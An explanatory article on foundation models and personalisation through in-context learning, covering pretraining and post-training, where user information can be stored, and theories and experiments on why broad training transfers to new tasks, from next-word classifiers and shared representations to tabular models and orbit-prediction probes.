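# Foundation models as a general base, and personalisation through in-context learning

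## What a foundation model is, and what it means to adapt one in context

A foundation model is an AI model that a developer trains once on a large and varied dataset, and that the developer or others then adapt to many tasks. Assistants such as ChatGPT run on foundation models. Some of the adaptation happens before release, and some happens while a person is using the assistant, when earlier messages or saved notes about that person enter the text the model works from and shift its answers towards what they want. Personalisation means that a model's responses depend in this way on who the user is.

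The term "foundation model" comes from a group of more than a hundred researchers at Stanford University. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) applies it to any model that is trained on broad data and "can be adapted (e.g., fine-tuned) to a wide range of downstream tasks". Fine-tuning is further training that changes the model for a particular use. The initial training is generally self-supervised, which means that the exercises are made from the data itself, for example by blanking out a word in a sentence, and nobody has to label anything by hand. The group's examples were the text models BERT and GPT-3, and CLIP, which handles both images and text. According to Bommasani and Liang, in *Reflections on Foundation Models*, the Stanford centre held a tournament between candidate names, including "platform model" and "pluripotent model",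 and chose "foundation" because a foundation comes first and is unfinished on its own.

California has since put a similar definition into law. The definition in SB 53, quoted in Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025), covers models that are trained on broad data, designed for "generality of output" and adaptable to many distinctive tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) instead uses "general-purpose AI" for models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The terms overlap heavily, but "general-purpose" describes what a system can do, while "foundation" describes its role as a base for other people's work.

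Foundation models replaced the habit of training one model per task. A team that wanted to sort film reviews into favourable and hostile collected labelled reviews and trained a classifier, and a team that wanted to translate started from scratch. According to Bommasani and colleagues, one general machine learning algorithm could already serve many applications in the 1990s, but experts still wrote task-specific code to extract useful features from text or images. Deep learning automated that step from about 2010. Around 2019, after BERT, researchers in language processing accepted that one pretrained model could be the starting point for nearly everything they did.

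The Stanford report identifies two themes in this history. One is emergence, which it defines as behaviour that is "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed", meaning that an ability comes out of training without anyone writing it in. In *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models*, Steinhardt (2021) replied that this is closer to self-organisation, and reserved "emergence" for a qualitative change that results from a quantitative one, as when ice melts. One of his examples is arithmetic, which appeared in GPT-3 with a thirtyfold increase in model size. The Stanford definition concerns how an ability arises, so it would hold even if every ability grew slowly and visibly. Steinhardt's definition comes with a forecast that some abilities will arrive suddenly and leave little time to prepare.

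Homogenisation, the second theme, is the tendency of many applications to be built on the same few models. Cost encourages this because, as *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) points out, foundation models are so expensive to make that their owners have to spread the expense over many uses. An improvement to the base then reaches every product built on it, and so does a defect. Bommasani and Liang call this a double-edged sword, and Steinhardt adds that it creates inertia, because a base that so much depends on is hard to change once people notice a fault.

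### Tokens, weights and the stages of training

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It processes them using its weights, which are numbers set during training; GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, has 175 billion. In the Transformer, the design behind GPT-3 and its successors, the model scores how relevant other tokens in the text are to each token and mixes in information from them according to those scores. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, gives the example of "bank", which the model can treat as a riverside or a business depending on whether "river" appears nearby. Information in a prompt affects the answer through the same process.

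Pretraining is the first and most general stage of training. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure compares those probabilities with the token that actually follows. For a text of T tokens x₁, x₂, …, and weights θ, the quantity to minimise is

L(θ) = −(1/T) · Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁ ; θ)

The training loss is the average penalty per token, where the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token, given the tokens before it. In an invented example, a model processes the text "the dog barked" with one token per word. It gives a probability of 0.10 to "the" as the opening word, 0.02 to "dog" after "the", and 0.50 to "barked" after "the dog". The penalties are 2.30, 3.91 and 0.69, and their average is 2.30. Raising e to that power gives 10, so across this text the model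 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. If a small change to the weights raises the probability of "barked" to 0.80, its penalty falls to 0.22 and the average to 2.15. Training consists of a very large number of such changes. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, about 60% of them from a filtered crawl of the web and the rest from other web pages, books and Wikipedia.

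The formula has no term for translation, medical knowledge or any particular reader. The model acquired whatever abilities it has in these areas because they made the next token easier to predict.

A model fresh from pretraining continues text rather than trying to help the user. Post-training is further training that changes the model's weights to turn it into an assistant with intended behaviour. *WildTrace* (2026) describes the current recipe. Developers first fine-tune the model on examples of instructions and good responses. They then train it on pairs of responses in which people preferred one, which makes the preferred kind more probable. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several responses to a question and training favours those that earn a higher reward.

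OpenAI's InstructGPT, whose figures Türkoğlu collects, is an early example of how much a little post-training could do. It was GPT-3 with further training on human feedback. Human raters preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. For the largest models, the two stages of added training took 4.9 and 60 units of computation, together less than 2% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. That ratio is now dated. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* relays the finding that capability gains increasingly come from post-training. In one case that Türkoğlu cites, reinforcement learning alone raised the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on a mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9%. Broad pretraining therefore does not fully explain why a present-day assistant is good at many things.

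Post-training also fits the model to the preferences of the people who rated its answers. InstructGPT used about 40 labellers, mostly English-speaking, and its developers acknowledged that the group did not represent everyone who would use the model. A user with different tastes gets an assistant tuned to the raters' preferences, unless the model is given further information about what that user prefers.

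### Learning from the prompt

The context is all the text or other data that a model takes as input when it produces a response. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, tested how well the model could perform tasks specified only in its context. In the zero-shot condition, the model received only an instruction, such as a request to translate English into French. In the one-shot condition, it also received one worked example. In the few-shot condition, it received as many examples as would fit in its 2,048-token context, typically 10 to 100. None of these conditions changed the model's weights. Fine-tuning, by contrast, changed the weights for each task and typically required thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples.

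The effect is clear in that paper's results on WebQuestions, a set of factual questions that the model had to answer without consulting any document. GPT-3 got 14.4% right with no examples, 25.3% with one and 41.5% with many. T5-11B, which its developers had fine-tuned for the task, scored 37.4%, or 44.7% with an additional stage of specialised pretraining. The absolute scores are out of date, since every current assistant is stronger than GPT-3, but the comparison still matters because GPT-3's score nearly tripled with no change to its weights.

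The examples' contribution is less obvious. They could not have taught GPT-3 many of the facts needed for the test, so most of those must have been in the weights already. Brown and colleagues suspected that the style of the questions or answers was unfamiliar to the model. The gain was far smaller on TriviaQA, another quiz, where the score rose from 64.3% to 71.2%. The result on a third test, LAMBADA, is consistent with this. The task is to supply the last word of a passage, and the examples, written as sentences with a blank at the end, made it clear that the answer should be exactly one word. Accuracy rose from 76.2% to 86.4% with several examples but fell to 72.5% with one, perhaps because one was too few to establish the pattern.

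In-context learning is a change in how a model does a task that comes from what is in its context, while its weights stay the same. This definition is deliberately loose about mechanism. Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns a new task on the spot or recognises one from pretraining. The difference matters for personalisation. A model told that its user is vegetarian may only need to recognise a familiar type, since many people on the internet are vegetarians. A user's private shorthand for her laboratory samples is a harder case, because the training data may contain nothing like it.

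### Where information about a user can sit

A provider can adapt an assistant to a particular person either by training the model's weights on that person's data or by adding information about the person to the context, which is the text the model reads.

Fine-tuning and in-context learning differ most visibly in how much storage they need. A complete personal copy of a model the size of GPT-3, at two bytes per weight, would occupy 350 gigabytes for each user. Bommasani and colleagues describe methods that freeze most of the model and train a small addition, sometimes matching full fine-tuning with a thousandth as many changed weights. That would reduce storage to roughly 350 megabytes per user. With in-context learning, a page of notes about a user takes a few kilobytes, and every user can share the same model. The overall saving is somewhat smaller because the model has to process the notes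 again with each request that includes them, and they take up space in the context that other material could use.

The context is also quicker to change. A corrected note takes effect at the next response, whereas correcting the weights requires training examples, a training run and checks that nothing else broke. Türkoğlu reports an experiment in which a question-answering system drew on a searchable copy of Wikipedia from 2016. The system named world leaders correctly 70% of the time for 2016 and 4% of the time for 2018. Swapping in another edition changed the answers without retraining the model that wrote them. The same technique, retrieval, can select relevant notes about a person from a store and add them to the context.

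For the person concerned, the difference between storing information in weights and in a note matters most when they want it deleted. Models can memorise sensitive passages from their training data and reproduce them on request, and European data-protection law gives people a right to be forgotten. Yet removing one person's influence from billions of weights is a research problem, and Bommasani and colleagues reported in 2021 that nobody had studied it in depth for foundation models. A note is text, so its keeper can erase it. But erasing the note does not remove any copies the provider keeps in its logs, and if the provider trains a later model on the conversations, the information enters that model's weights.

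Anyone can read a note and see whether it is wrong or intrusive, which nobody can do with a model's 175 billion parameters. But reading the note doesn't show how the model used it. To find that out, someone has to ask the model the same question with and without the note and compare the answers.

In such an experiment, two people might ask the same assistant which programming language they should learn first. The first person's context contains the note "works in a biology lab, wants to analyse spreadsheets of measurements", and the second person's contains "aged 14, wants to make games that run in a web browser". The assistant begins its reply with "I would start with", and the model calculates the probability of the next word. For the biologist it might give 0.70 to "Python" and 0.05 to "JavaScript", and for the teenager 0.20 and 0.60. (The numbers are again invented.) In the notation used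 for pretraining, θ is the same in both calculations, and only the tokens to the right of the bar, which include the note, differ.

The model itself has not changed for either person. Swapping their notes would swap the recommendations. Without the notes, the model would assign the same probabilities to its possible replies for both people, though the wording they receive might still differ because assistants usually pick each word with some randomness. The effect ends with the conversation unless something outside the model stores the notes and adds them to the next one, as the memory features of current products do. An assistant that seems to have got to know its user over several months may therefore have the same weights as on the first day and a longer file of stored notes.

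The idea of a general base that can be personalised in context involves two claims. The first is that a broad base transfers, meaning that training a model on general data improves its performance on tasks and in fields it wasn't specifically trained for. The second is that context can adapt that base to an individual well enough, and for long enough, to be useful. Neither claim implies the other. A model might be excellent at chemistry and law but still make poor use of what a user said last week.

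Adapting a model in context raises a safety question because the behaviour a user meets depends on both the base model and the context. For example, Türkoğlu recounts a test of toxic language in which InstructGPT produced less toxic text than GPT-3 when the prompt asked it to be respectful, but not when that request was left out. A developer can test a set of weights thoroughly before release, but not with every file of notes that millions of people will later build up. A model that behaves well with an empty context may behave differently once those notes are added.

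## Theories of why training on general data should help with many tasks

The no-free-lunch theorems give a mathematical reason to doubt that broad training should transfer to other tasks at all. They show that no single learning algorithm can do well on every problem without strong assumptions about the problems. Suppose a model has to label ten new films as good or bad. The true labels could fall in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, and whatever the model predicts, it gets five right on average across those 1,024 possibilities. Earlier training on other films, or on the whole internet, doesn't change that average, because any improvement on some sets of labels is offset by worse predictions on others.

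The usual reply is that the problems people care about are not a random draw from all possible ones. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) develops this idea using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given piece of data. Fewer than one in 1,024 strings of bits can be produced by a program more than ten bits shorter than the string, so almost every possible set of labels is close to noise, with no rule to find. But real problems share a lot of structure, which a learner that favours simple answers can exploit in many fields. The paper argues that neural networks are biased towards simple answers in roughly this way.

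This shows that a general learner is possible, but not that web text contains what a given task needs. Pretraining also can't supply arbitrary information, such as a user's private shorthand for her laboratory samples. So any theory of transfer needs an assumption that connects the training data to the later tasks.

### Tasks as sentence completion

In a film review, "I kept checking my watch. This movie is" will more often continue with "awful" than with "great". A model that predicts the next word well has therefore already learned much of what it needs to sort reviews by sentiment. Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020) formalised this observation as a theorem in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*.

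Saunshi and colleagues keep the language model unchanged and add a linear classifier, which multiplies the probability of each possible next word by a weight and sums the results. In the simplest case, a classifier for reviews gives "great" a weight of +1, "awful" −1 and every other word 0. If the model gives "great" a probability of 0.02 and "awful" 0.12, the sum is −0.10, so the classifier labels the review negative. They call a task "natural" if such a classifier would do well with the true next-word probabilities, meaning how often each word really follows such a text.

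The theorem then limits how badly the classifier can do with a real model's imperfect probabilities:

task loss ≤ τ + √(2B²ε / γ)

Here ε is the gap between the model's prediction loss and the lowest achievable loss, τ is the loss that would remain even with the true probabilities, and B is the largest weight the classifier may use. The quantity γ measures how well the pretraining text covers the task. If the task's reviews make up a thousandth of that text, γ is 0.001.

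The proof starts from Pinsker's inequality, a standard result implying that a model with a small excess loss must assign probabilities close to the true ones. On average over the whole training corpus, the squared error in the classifier's output is at most 2B² times the excess loss. Restricting the average to the task's part of the corpus can multiply it by up to 1/γ. Taking the square root then gives a bound on the ordinary error.

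For example, suppose τ is zero and 2B²/γ is 1. The bound is 0.2 when ε is 0.04 and 0.1 when ε is 0.01, so the gap in prediction loss has to shrink to a quarter for the bound to halve. The hinge loss, a common training penalty, is never smaller than the error rate, so if the bound is on this loss, the classifier would mislabel at most 20% of reviews in the first case and 10% in the second.

A constant of 1 is optimistic, though. The hinge loss reaches zero only when the classifier's output is at least 1 in the right direction, and that output can't exceed B times the total probability of the telling words. If those words share 10% of the probability, B must be at least 10 for the loss to reach zero. With ε at 0.01, the bound is then √2, or about 1.41, even if γ is 1. A classifier that always outputs zero has a hinge loss of only 1, so the bound is uninformative here. A small γ loosens the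 bound further, because in the worst case all of the model's errors fall on the thousandth of the corpus that the task uses. Saunshi and colleagues regard that case as pessimistic and prove a tighter bound for errors that are spread more evenly. Zhao (2026) notes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that bounds elsewhere in deep learning theory can also be valid but numerically loose.

The underlying idea worked better in experiments than the bound suggests. Saunshi and colleagues tested a small version of GPT-2 on sentences from film reviews. A linear classifier using the probabilities of 30 or fewer telling words was right 82.6% of the time, compared with 67.5% for one using random mixtures of all the word probabilities. Adding a prompt such as "This movie is" raised the telling-word classifier's accuracy to 85.4%. This fits the theory, since the prompt makes telling words more probable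 and allows a smaller B. (Bayesian accounts instead treat a prompt as evidence about which task the text belongs to.) A classifier using the model's internal features reached 87.5% without the prompt, an advantage the theory only partly accounts for.

The bound explains little when a task does not resemble text completion. For example, whether a review contains an even number of words has almost no effect on what anyone would write next. Even with the true probabilities, the classifier would do little better than chance, so τ would be near 1 and would stay there if ε fell to zero. The theorem also covers only classification, which excludes much of what people ask of an assistant, such as writing a program that runs.

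### Features that many tasks share

Another argument applies to any kind of data, not just text. A photo classifier for dogs and one for tumours both need to detect edges and textures, so a system that has learned those features for one task can reuse them for the other. Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, write each task as fⱼ∘h. The shared function h turns an input into features, and the simpler function fⱼ turns the features into an answer to task j. They prove that the data needed to learn h from t tasks grows as C(H) + t·C(F), where C(H) and C(F) measure the complexity of the families of functions that h and the fⱼ are chosen from. Once h is accurate, the data needed for a new task grows only with C(F).

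Counting parameters shows roughly how much sharing h reduces what must be learned. Suppose each input has 1,000 measurements and every task depends on the same 10 combinations of them. Then h has 10,000 parameters and each fⱼ has 10. Learning 500 tasks together requires fitting 10,000 + 500 × 10 = 15,000 parameters, compared with 500 × 1,000 = 500,000 if they are learned separately. Once h is learned, a 501st task requires fitting 10 parameters instead of 1,000, so it needs far fewer examples.

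This works only if the training tasks are diverse. If all 500 happen to use the same three features, nothing in training pushes the model to learn the other seven, and another 500 tasks of the same type wouldn't help. *Representation Learning Beyond Linear Prediction Functions* (2021) states the condition formally. The training tasks are (ν, μ)-diverse if, for every candidate representation h and every target task in a given class,

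lowest error on the target using h ≤ ν × (lowest error on the training tasks using h) + μ

With ν = 2 and μ = 0.01, a representation that is within 0.03 of the ideal on the training tasks is within 0.07 of it on any target task. When the training tasks use only three features, a representation that drops the other seven has no error on those tasks but a large error on some target tasks. The inequality then holds only if μ is too large to be useful.

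Nobody can check this condition for a foundation model, because it covers every possible representation and target tasks that users have not thought of yet. It also assumes that the target tasks depend on the representation h. Pretraining on text is formally a single task, although predicting the next word of a recipe arguably uses different features from predicting the next word of a legal contract. Nobody knows how many distinct features predicting web text uses.

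Later results relax some of this. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a survey of theory about large language models, describes a bound on the gap between a set of models' performance on their training data and on new data. The bound depends on how briefly one can encode the models for all the tasks together, not on the raw number of weights. If shared structure cuts that joint encoding to a quarter of its length, the bound roughly halves. In another result from the survey, a single model trained on every source of data has a better guarantee than a separate model for each source, provided the sources are similar enough and the single model has enough capacity. Unrelated data comes with no such guarantee, so breadth alone is not sufficient.

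None of this identifies the features that training will find. *Contextures* (2025) proposes a general answer. In training, each input X has a partner A. For text the partner can be the next word, and in the image example given by *Eigenfunction Extraction for Ordered Representation Learning* (2025) it is an altered copy of the same picture. The theory calls the partner a "context", which is a different use of the word from the context of a prompt. Its central object is the expectation operator T. For any way g of scoring partners, T gives the average score of the partners that go with an input x:

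(Tg)(x) = E[ g(A) | X = x ]

In a small example, the phrases "the soup was", "the stew was", "the invoice was" and "the rent was" are equally common, and the next word is either "tasty" or "overdue". The probability of "tasty" is 0.8 after the two food phrases and 0.2 after the other two. If "tasty" scores +1 and "overdue" scores −1, T gives +0.6 for soup and stew and −0.6 for invoice and rent, which is a feature that separates food from money owed. Its size, 0.6, is its singular value. This would be 0 if the next word had nothing to do with the phrase and 1 if the phrase completely determined the next word.

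Real data has a very large number of these features, called singular functions. According to the theory, the best d-dimensional representation recovers the d features with the largest singular values. *Contextures: The Mechanism of Representation Learning* (2025) compares this to principal component analysis, which summarises a table of data by the few directions in which it varies most. The singular values shrink faster when inputs and their partners are less closely associated. With a weak association, only a few features carry any information, while a partner that almost identifies the input produces more than d features with large singular values.

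A representation is therefore useful for a task to the extent that a weighted sum of its d features can reproduce the right answers. In the example, soup and stew have the same value, so the representation doesn't help with a task that requires telling them apart. If a representation keeps the first 30 singular functions and a task depends only on the 40th, a linear classifier on those features can't capture any of it. This is the most precise of the accounts, but it is hard to apply because computing the singular functions requires the true joint distribution of inputs and partners, which nobody has for web text. The theory also describes the ideal result of training, which a real training run may not reach.

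### Whether models converge on one representation

Features in the contexture account depend on the ratio of how often an input and its partner occur together to how often they would by chance. If a collection of photographs and a collection of sentences had the same ratios, training on either should produce the same features. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make a related argument that networks trained on different data, with different objectives, are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". Such a representation would be useful for any task grounded in the real world, which would explain transfer.

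Their derivation assumes a world of discrete events and observations that correspond to them one to one. A learner trains to distinguish pairs of observations that occurred close together from random pairs. At its optimum, the similarity between two observations a and b equals, up to a constant, their pointwise mutual information:

log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b)) ]

If thunder and rain each occur in 10% of time windows, they would occur together in 1% if they were independent. If they actually occur together in 4%, the ratio is 0.04/0.01 = 4, and its natural logarithm is 1.39. Observations that correspond one-to-one with events preserve these probabilities, so a learner trained on photographs and one trained on captions should arrive at the same similarities. For example, Huh and colleagues found that the co-occurrence of colours in images and in text gave roughly the same arrangement of colours,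 close to how people perceive them.

Huh and colleagues expect larger and more general models to form more similar representations for three reasons. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, a bigger model is more likely to contain the best one, and deep networks tend towards simple solutions. They acknowledge that their argument has a weak assumption, which is that observations map one-to-one onto the underlying world. A picture can't convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", and a description of a solar eclipse leaves out much of what it is like to watch one. They also accept that a system built for a single purpose may do better with shortcuts than with an accurate representation of the world.

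To measure convergence between vision and language models, Huh and colleagues gave Wikipedia images to the vision models and the matching captions to the language models. For each image and its caption, they found the ten nearest images according to the vision model and the ten nearest captions according to the language model, then counted how many pairs appeared in both lists. Better language models overlapped more with vision models, but the highest score was 0.16 out of 1, or 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten, compared with about 0.1 expected by chance among the test's 1,024 pairs. They left open whether this agreement is strong or weak. They also compared 78 vision models and found that those which transferred well to other tasks resembled one another more. This finding is the most relevant to transfer, but it is a correlation, and some of it would appear anyway if developers copied one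 another's designs and data.

Several groups have since retested the result. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, suspected that 1,024 pairs were too few. In a small collection, the nearest match to a photo of a car may be any other car, so both models pick it. With millions of items, the vision model finds a car in the same pose and the language model finds a caption about the same make. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million, the overlap between image and text models for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models that handled the same kind of data still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. When they instead counted the nearest 1% of the collection as neighbours, the overlap between images and text held steady as the collection grew. They conclude that the models share broad categories but arrange the detail within them differently.

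Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the fall is at least partly an effect of scale, because an item's ten nearest neighbours are closer to it in a larger collection, which makes the test stricter. That seems right, but the fall still counts against the strong form of the hypothesis, because models that had fully converged should also agree on the detail, and models of the same kind largely pass the stricter test.

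A separate dispute is over how to measure similarity. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that similarity scores can rise just because models have longer feature vectors or more layers to search for a match. They shuffled the pairs of images and captions to find the scores that unrelated data would produce, then corrected for them. After the correction, the correlation with language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for centred kernel alignment, which compares the whole arrangement of the data at once, but stayed near 0.85 for neighbour overlap. They therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models come to agree on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between them. Shi and colleagues object that the drop can come from applying the correction to the best score across all layers. With the layer fixed, the upward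 trend with model size remained, so they consider it an open question whether the whole arrangement converges.

It is also unsettled whether better models are still becoming more alike. Koepke and colleagues evaluated 55 language models and found that, on tests of reasoning and knowledge, recent ones no longer followed the trend of 2024. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, attribute some of this to bad captions. Across 21 language models, the correlation between scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and alignment with a vision model was 0.46 with Wikipedia's noisy captions. It was 0.66 with detailed captions written by people, and 0.59 when the researchers cut those captions to a tenth of their length. Some pairs of vision and language models overlapped by more than 0.3, higher than CLIP, which was trained to match images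 with text. Models of the same kind reached about 0.5. But Herbst and colleagues also used 1,024 pairs at a time, so their result does not settle the disagreement over detail. They found no significant correlation for GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, which suggests that a model can get better at mathematics without becoming more like a vision model.

Even if models' representations aligned perfectly, researchers would still have to interpret that alignment. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers disagree about what the representations are supposed to be converging to. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but argues that they cannot converge to a probability distribution over events, because such a distribution is not a representation. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026),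 correlation-based measures cannot distinguish a genuine representation of the world from a spurious association that two models share. Koepke and colleagues also cite work from 2025 in which models behaved alike although their internal representations did not match. Models may therefore not need similar representations to share abilities, and the evidence so far supports little more than agreement on broad categories.

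### What would count against these theories

Experiments can show that a proof's assumptions don't describe real models, even though they can't refute the proof itself. If transfer comes from sentence completion, a lower prediction loss should help most on tasks where a few words are enough to indicate the answer. Equal gains on tasks with no natural completion would mean that something else was responsible.

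The shared-structure account predicts that the variety of training data matters separately from its quantity. To test this, researchers could hold the amount of training data fixed, vary how many kinds of task it covers, and count the labelled examples a model then needs to learn a new task. If models trained on narrow data needed just as few examples, that would be evidence against the account. Experiments with tabular data and orbital mechanics provide evidence about related predictions. Contexture theory predicts more specifically that changing only the partner should change which tasks benefit. In the earlier example, a partner word that differed between soup and stew should make the two separable, even if the inputs and model size stayed the same.

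The strong form of the Platonic hypothesis predicts that, as models improve, agreement between image and text models should approach the agreement between models of the same kind, in detail as well as in broad categories. Koepke and colleagues' results count against this for the models they tested, though they checked the trend by varying the language models while keeping the vision models fixed. The hypothesis also led Huh and colleagues to predict that training on images should improve performance on text, and that larger models should make fewer false statements if their training data is rich and varied enough. These predictions about what models can do are better tests of transfer, since two models can have similar geometry but different abilities.

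## What experiments and model comparisons show about transfer

A test of transfer has to change something between training and use. *Foundation Models for Astrophysics* (Zhao and Ting, 2026) distinguishes transfer from generalisation, which means doing well on new examples from the same source as the training data. A model trained to estimate the temperatures of stars from one telescope's measurements generalises if it works on new stars seen by that telescope, and transfers if it remains useful with a different telescope or for estimating something other than temperature. The usual measure of transfer is how many labelled examples the model still needs after the change.

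### How much task data pretraining replaces

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, expressed the benefit of pretraining as an amount of data. They trained some language models on Python code alone and others on English text first and Python afterwards. They then worked out how much more Python a model of the same size would have needed, starting from scratch, to predict Python as well as the pretrained one. They called this the effective data transferred, D_T. When Python was scarce, it followed a simple formula:

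D_T = 19,000 × (D_F)^0.18 × N^0.38

D_F is the number of characters of Python in the fine-tuning data, and N is the number of weights in the model. For a model with 40 million weights and 300,000 characters of Python, the last two factors are about 9.7 and 774, so D_T is roughly 142 million characters. Pretraining on English was therefore worth about 475 times as much Python as the fine-tuning data contained. With ten times as much Python, D_T grows by only about half, and the ratio of D_T to D_F falls to about 70. Making the model ten times larger multiplies D_T by 2.4.

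Pretraining helps most when task data is scarce, and Zhao and Ting (2026) describe the same pattern. When Python data was plentiful, pretraining could make a small model perform worse than training it from scratch.

The numbers themselves are now mainly of historical interest. They come from models much smaller than current assistants, and they measure how well a model predicts code, not whether it can write a working program. The formula also doesn't cover in-context learning or account for the variety of the pretraining data. Later experiments suggest that variety matters more than quantity, at least for models that work with tables.

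### Transfer from a single table

A tabular foundation model predicts missing entries in a table. The user supplies a new table in which some rows have answers and others don't, and the model predicts the missing answers by in-context learning alone. Developers usually train these models on millions of artificial tables or on large collections of real ones, because they assume that only very diverse training data will cover the tables users bring.

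Ma, Shaheen and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Generalization Can Emerge in Tabular Foundation Models From a Single Table*. They trained 88 models from scratch, each on one real table. The training procedure repeatedly picked one column for the model to predict from some of the others, and each such combination counts as a task. With a table about colleges, for instance, one task might be to predict fees from location and enrolment, and another to predict enrolment from fees. They then tested every model on 107 tables that were not in the training data.

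On the 72 test tables that involved sorting rows into classes, models were scored by AUC, roughly the chance that a model ranks an example of the right class above one of the wrong class. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The model trained on the colleges table, which has 7,063 rows and 45 columns, scored 0.916, close to the score of a random forest, a standard method that is trained on each test table separately. Another model was trained only on images of handwritten digits, laid out as a table with one pixel per column, and it predicted California house prices well.

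The number of rows had little to do with these scores. A table of 2,126 foetal heart recordings with 36 columns produced 0.913, while a table of 1,025,009 poker hands with 11 columns produced only 0.706. When Ma and colleagues deleted more than 70% of the rows from the colleges table, the resulting model still did nearly as well as a random forest. Deleting about 70% of the columns reduced the model's performance to that of a simple linear model.

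The study's explanation is that a table's columns determine how many tasks it can supply. If any column can be the target and each of the others can be included or left out, 11 columns allow 11 × 2¹⁰ = 11,264 combinations, and 36 columns allow about 1.2 trillion. But tables with more columns don't always score higher. One table with 260 columns scored only 0.765, and another with 4,297 scored 0.870, both below many tables with fewer than 50. Columns that duplicate one another or contain mostly noise add tasks but give a model little more to learn.

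To separate tasks from columns, they kept the tables as they were and limited how many tasks the training procedure could draw from each. With five tasks, the models barely beat guessing. With tens of thousands, they did well. This is close to the experiment that the theory of shared features calls for, but it varies the number of tasks more than their kind, because all the tasks reuse the same columns. (Experiments with synthetic regression problems control the variety of tasks more directly.)

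Shaheen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Surprising Generalization Properties of Tabular Foundation Models*, extended the work to a collection of 1,732 tables. Keeping only tables with at least 30 columns made the model worse, even though tables with many columns had made the best single training sets. On the test tables with numerical answers, R², the share of the variation that the predictions account for, fell from 0.815 to 0.789. Many of the discarded tables were poor training sets alone, but they were useful in combination, apparently because they contain kinds of relationship that the others lack. Removing near-duplicate columns and skipping tables left with fewer than five columns raised R² to 0.828.

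A weak table also did no harm when paired with a strong one. The colleges table scored 0.918 alone in this study, and 0.919 together with a table that had scored 0.814. (The poker table scores 0.706 in the earlier paper and 0.777 in the later one, so scores from the two aren't interchangeable.) Choosing a training table from the same field as the test table didn't help. Training tables ranged from good preparation for almost every test table to good preparation for almost none.

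Digits and house prices have no facts in common, so the models must have carried over something more general. Shaheen and colleagues argue that the models learned a procedure: find the rows in the context that most resemble the new one and combine their answers. To test this, they had each of the 88 models predict answers for rows that were already in the context with their answers. The models that were best at recovering those answers also tended to be best on new rows, with a correlation of 0.89.

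Another experiment changed how the models compare rows. A Transformer normally compares two rows by applying one set of weights to the first and a different set to the second. Forcing the two sets to be identical turns the comparison into something close to a plain distance. This raised AUC by an average of 0.109 when the models were trained on three tables that had been poor training sets, but made almost no difference with three good ones or the full collection. A simple measure of similarity therefore seems to be enough, and models trained on the good tables had presumably learned one already.

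This evidence is fairly strong for tabular models, although Shaheen and colleagues say they cannot rule out other mechanisms. They also distinguish their findings from in-context learning in language models, which acquire the ability as a by-product of predicting text, whereas tabular models train for it directly. More generally, the experiments show that a model can adapt to a subject absent from its training data if training taught it how to use examples, but not that it knows anything about the subject beyond what those examples contain.

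### Good predictions without the expected law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, studied the opposite situation, in which the training data and the new task share an exact law. They trained a Transformer on simulated planetary orbits, given as sequences of positions, and it learned to predict the next positions very accurately. They then fine-tuned it to predict the force acting on a planet. In Newtonian mechanics, that force is

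F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. If the model had organised what it learned around this law, a modest amount of data on forces should have been enough for it to predict other forces correctly.

Vafa and colleagues found that a model trained to predict positions in solar systems predicted forces poorly. When they searched for a formula that fitted the predicted forces, they got expressions that looked nothing like Newton's law, and different samples of solar systems produced different expressions. They concluded that the model had learned shortcuts for predicting positions rather than a single general law. Their method, which they call an inductive-bias probe, fine-tunes a model on small datasets that a proposed law could have generated, then checks whether the model extends them as that law would. In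 the game Othello, their models tended to treat different board positions alike when the same next moves were legal in both, which makes sense for a model trained only to predict moves.

The result shows that a model can predict well without having found the underlying law. This matters for transfer because a new task may depend on what the model's shortcuts leave out. Astronomers predicted the planets' positions for centuries without a theory of gravity, and the model's training did not require it to find one either. According to Newton, the pull on a planet and its resistance to being moved are both proportional to its mass. The mass therefore almost cancels out, and a heavy planet follows nearly the same path as a light one, so a model can predict the path accurately without representing the force.

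Networks can learn general rules. Zhao and Ting describe small networks trained to add whole numbers and keep only the remainder after division by a prime. At first such a network memorises the sums in its training data and does no better than chance on others. If training continues long after the errors on the training data have reached zero, it can switch abruptly to a general method that works for sums it has never seen. The orbit model might also have transferred well to a task that needed only positions, such as predicting when a planet will pass in front of its star. The orbit experiment shows that a model can predict accurately without learning a reusable law, but not how often this happens.

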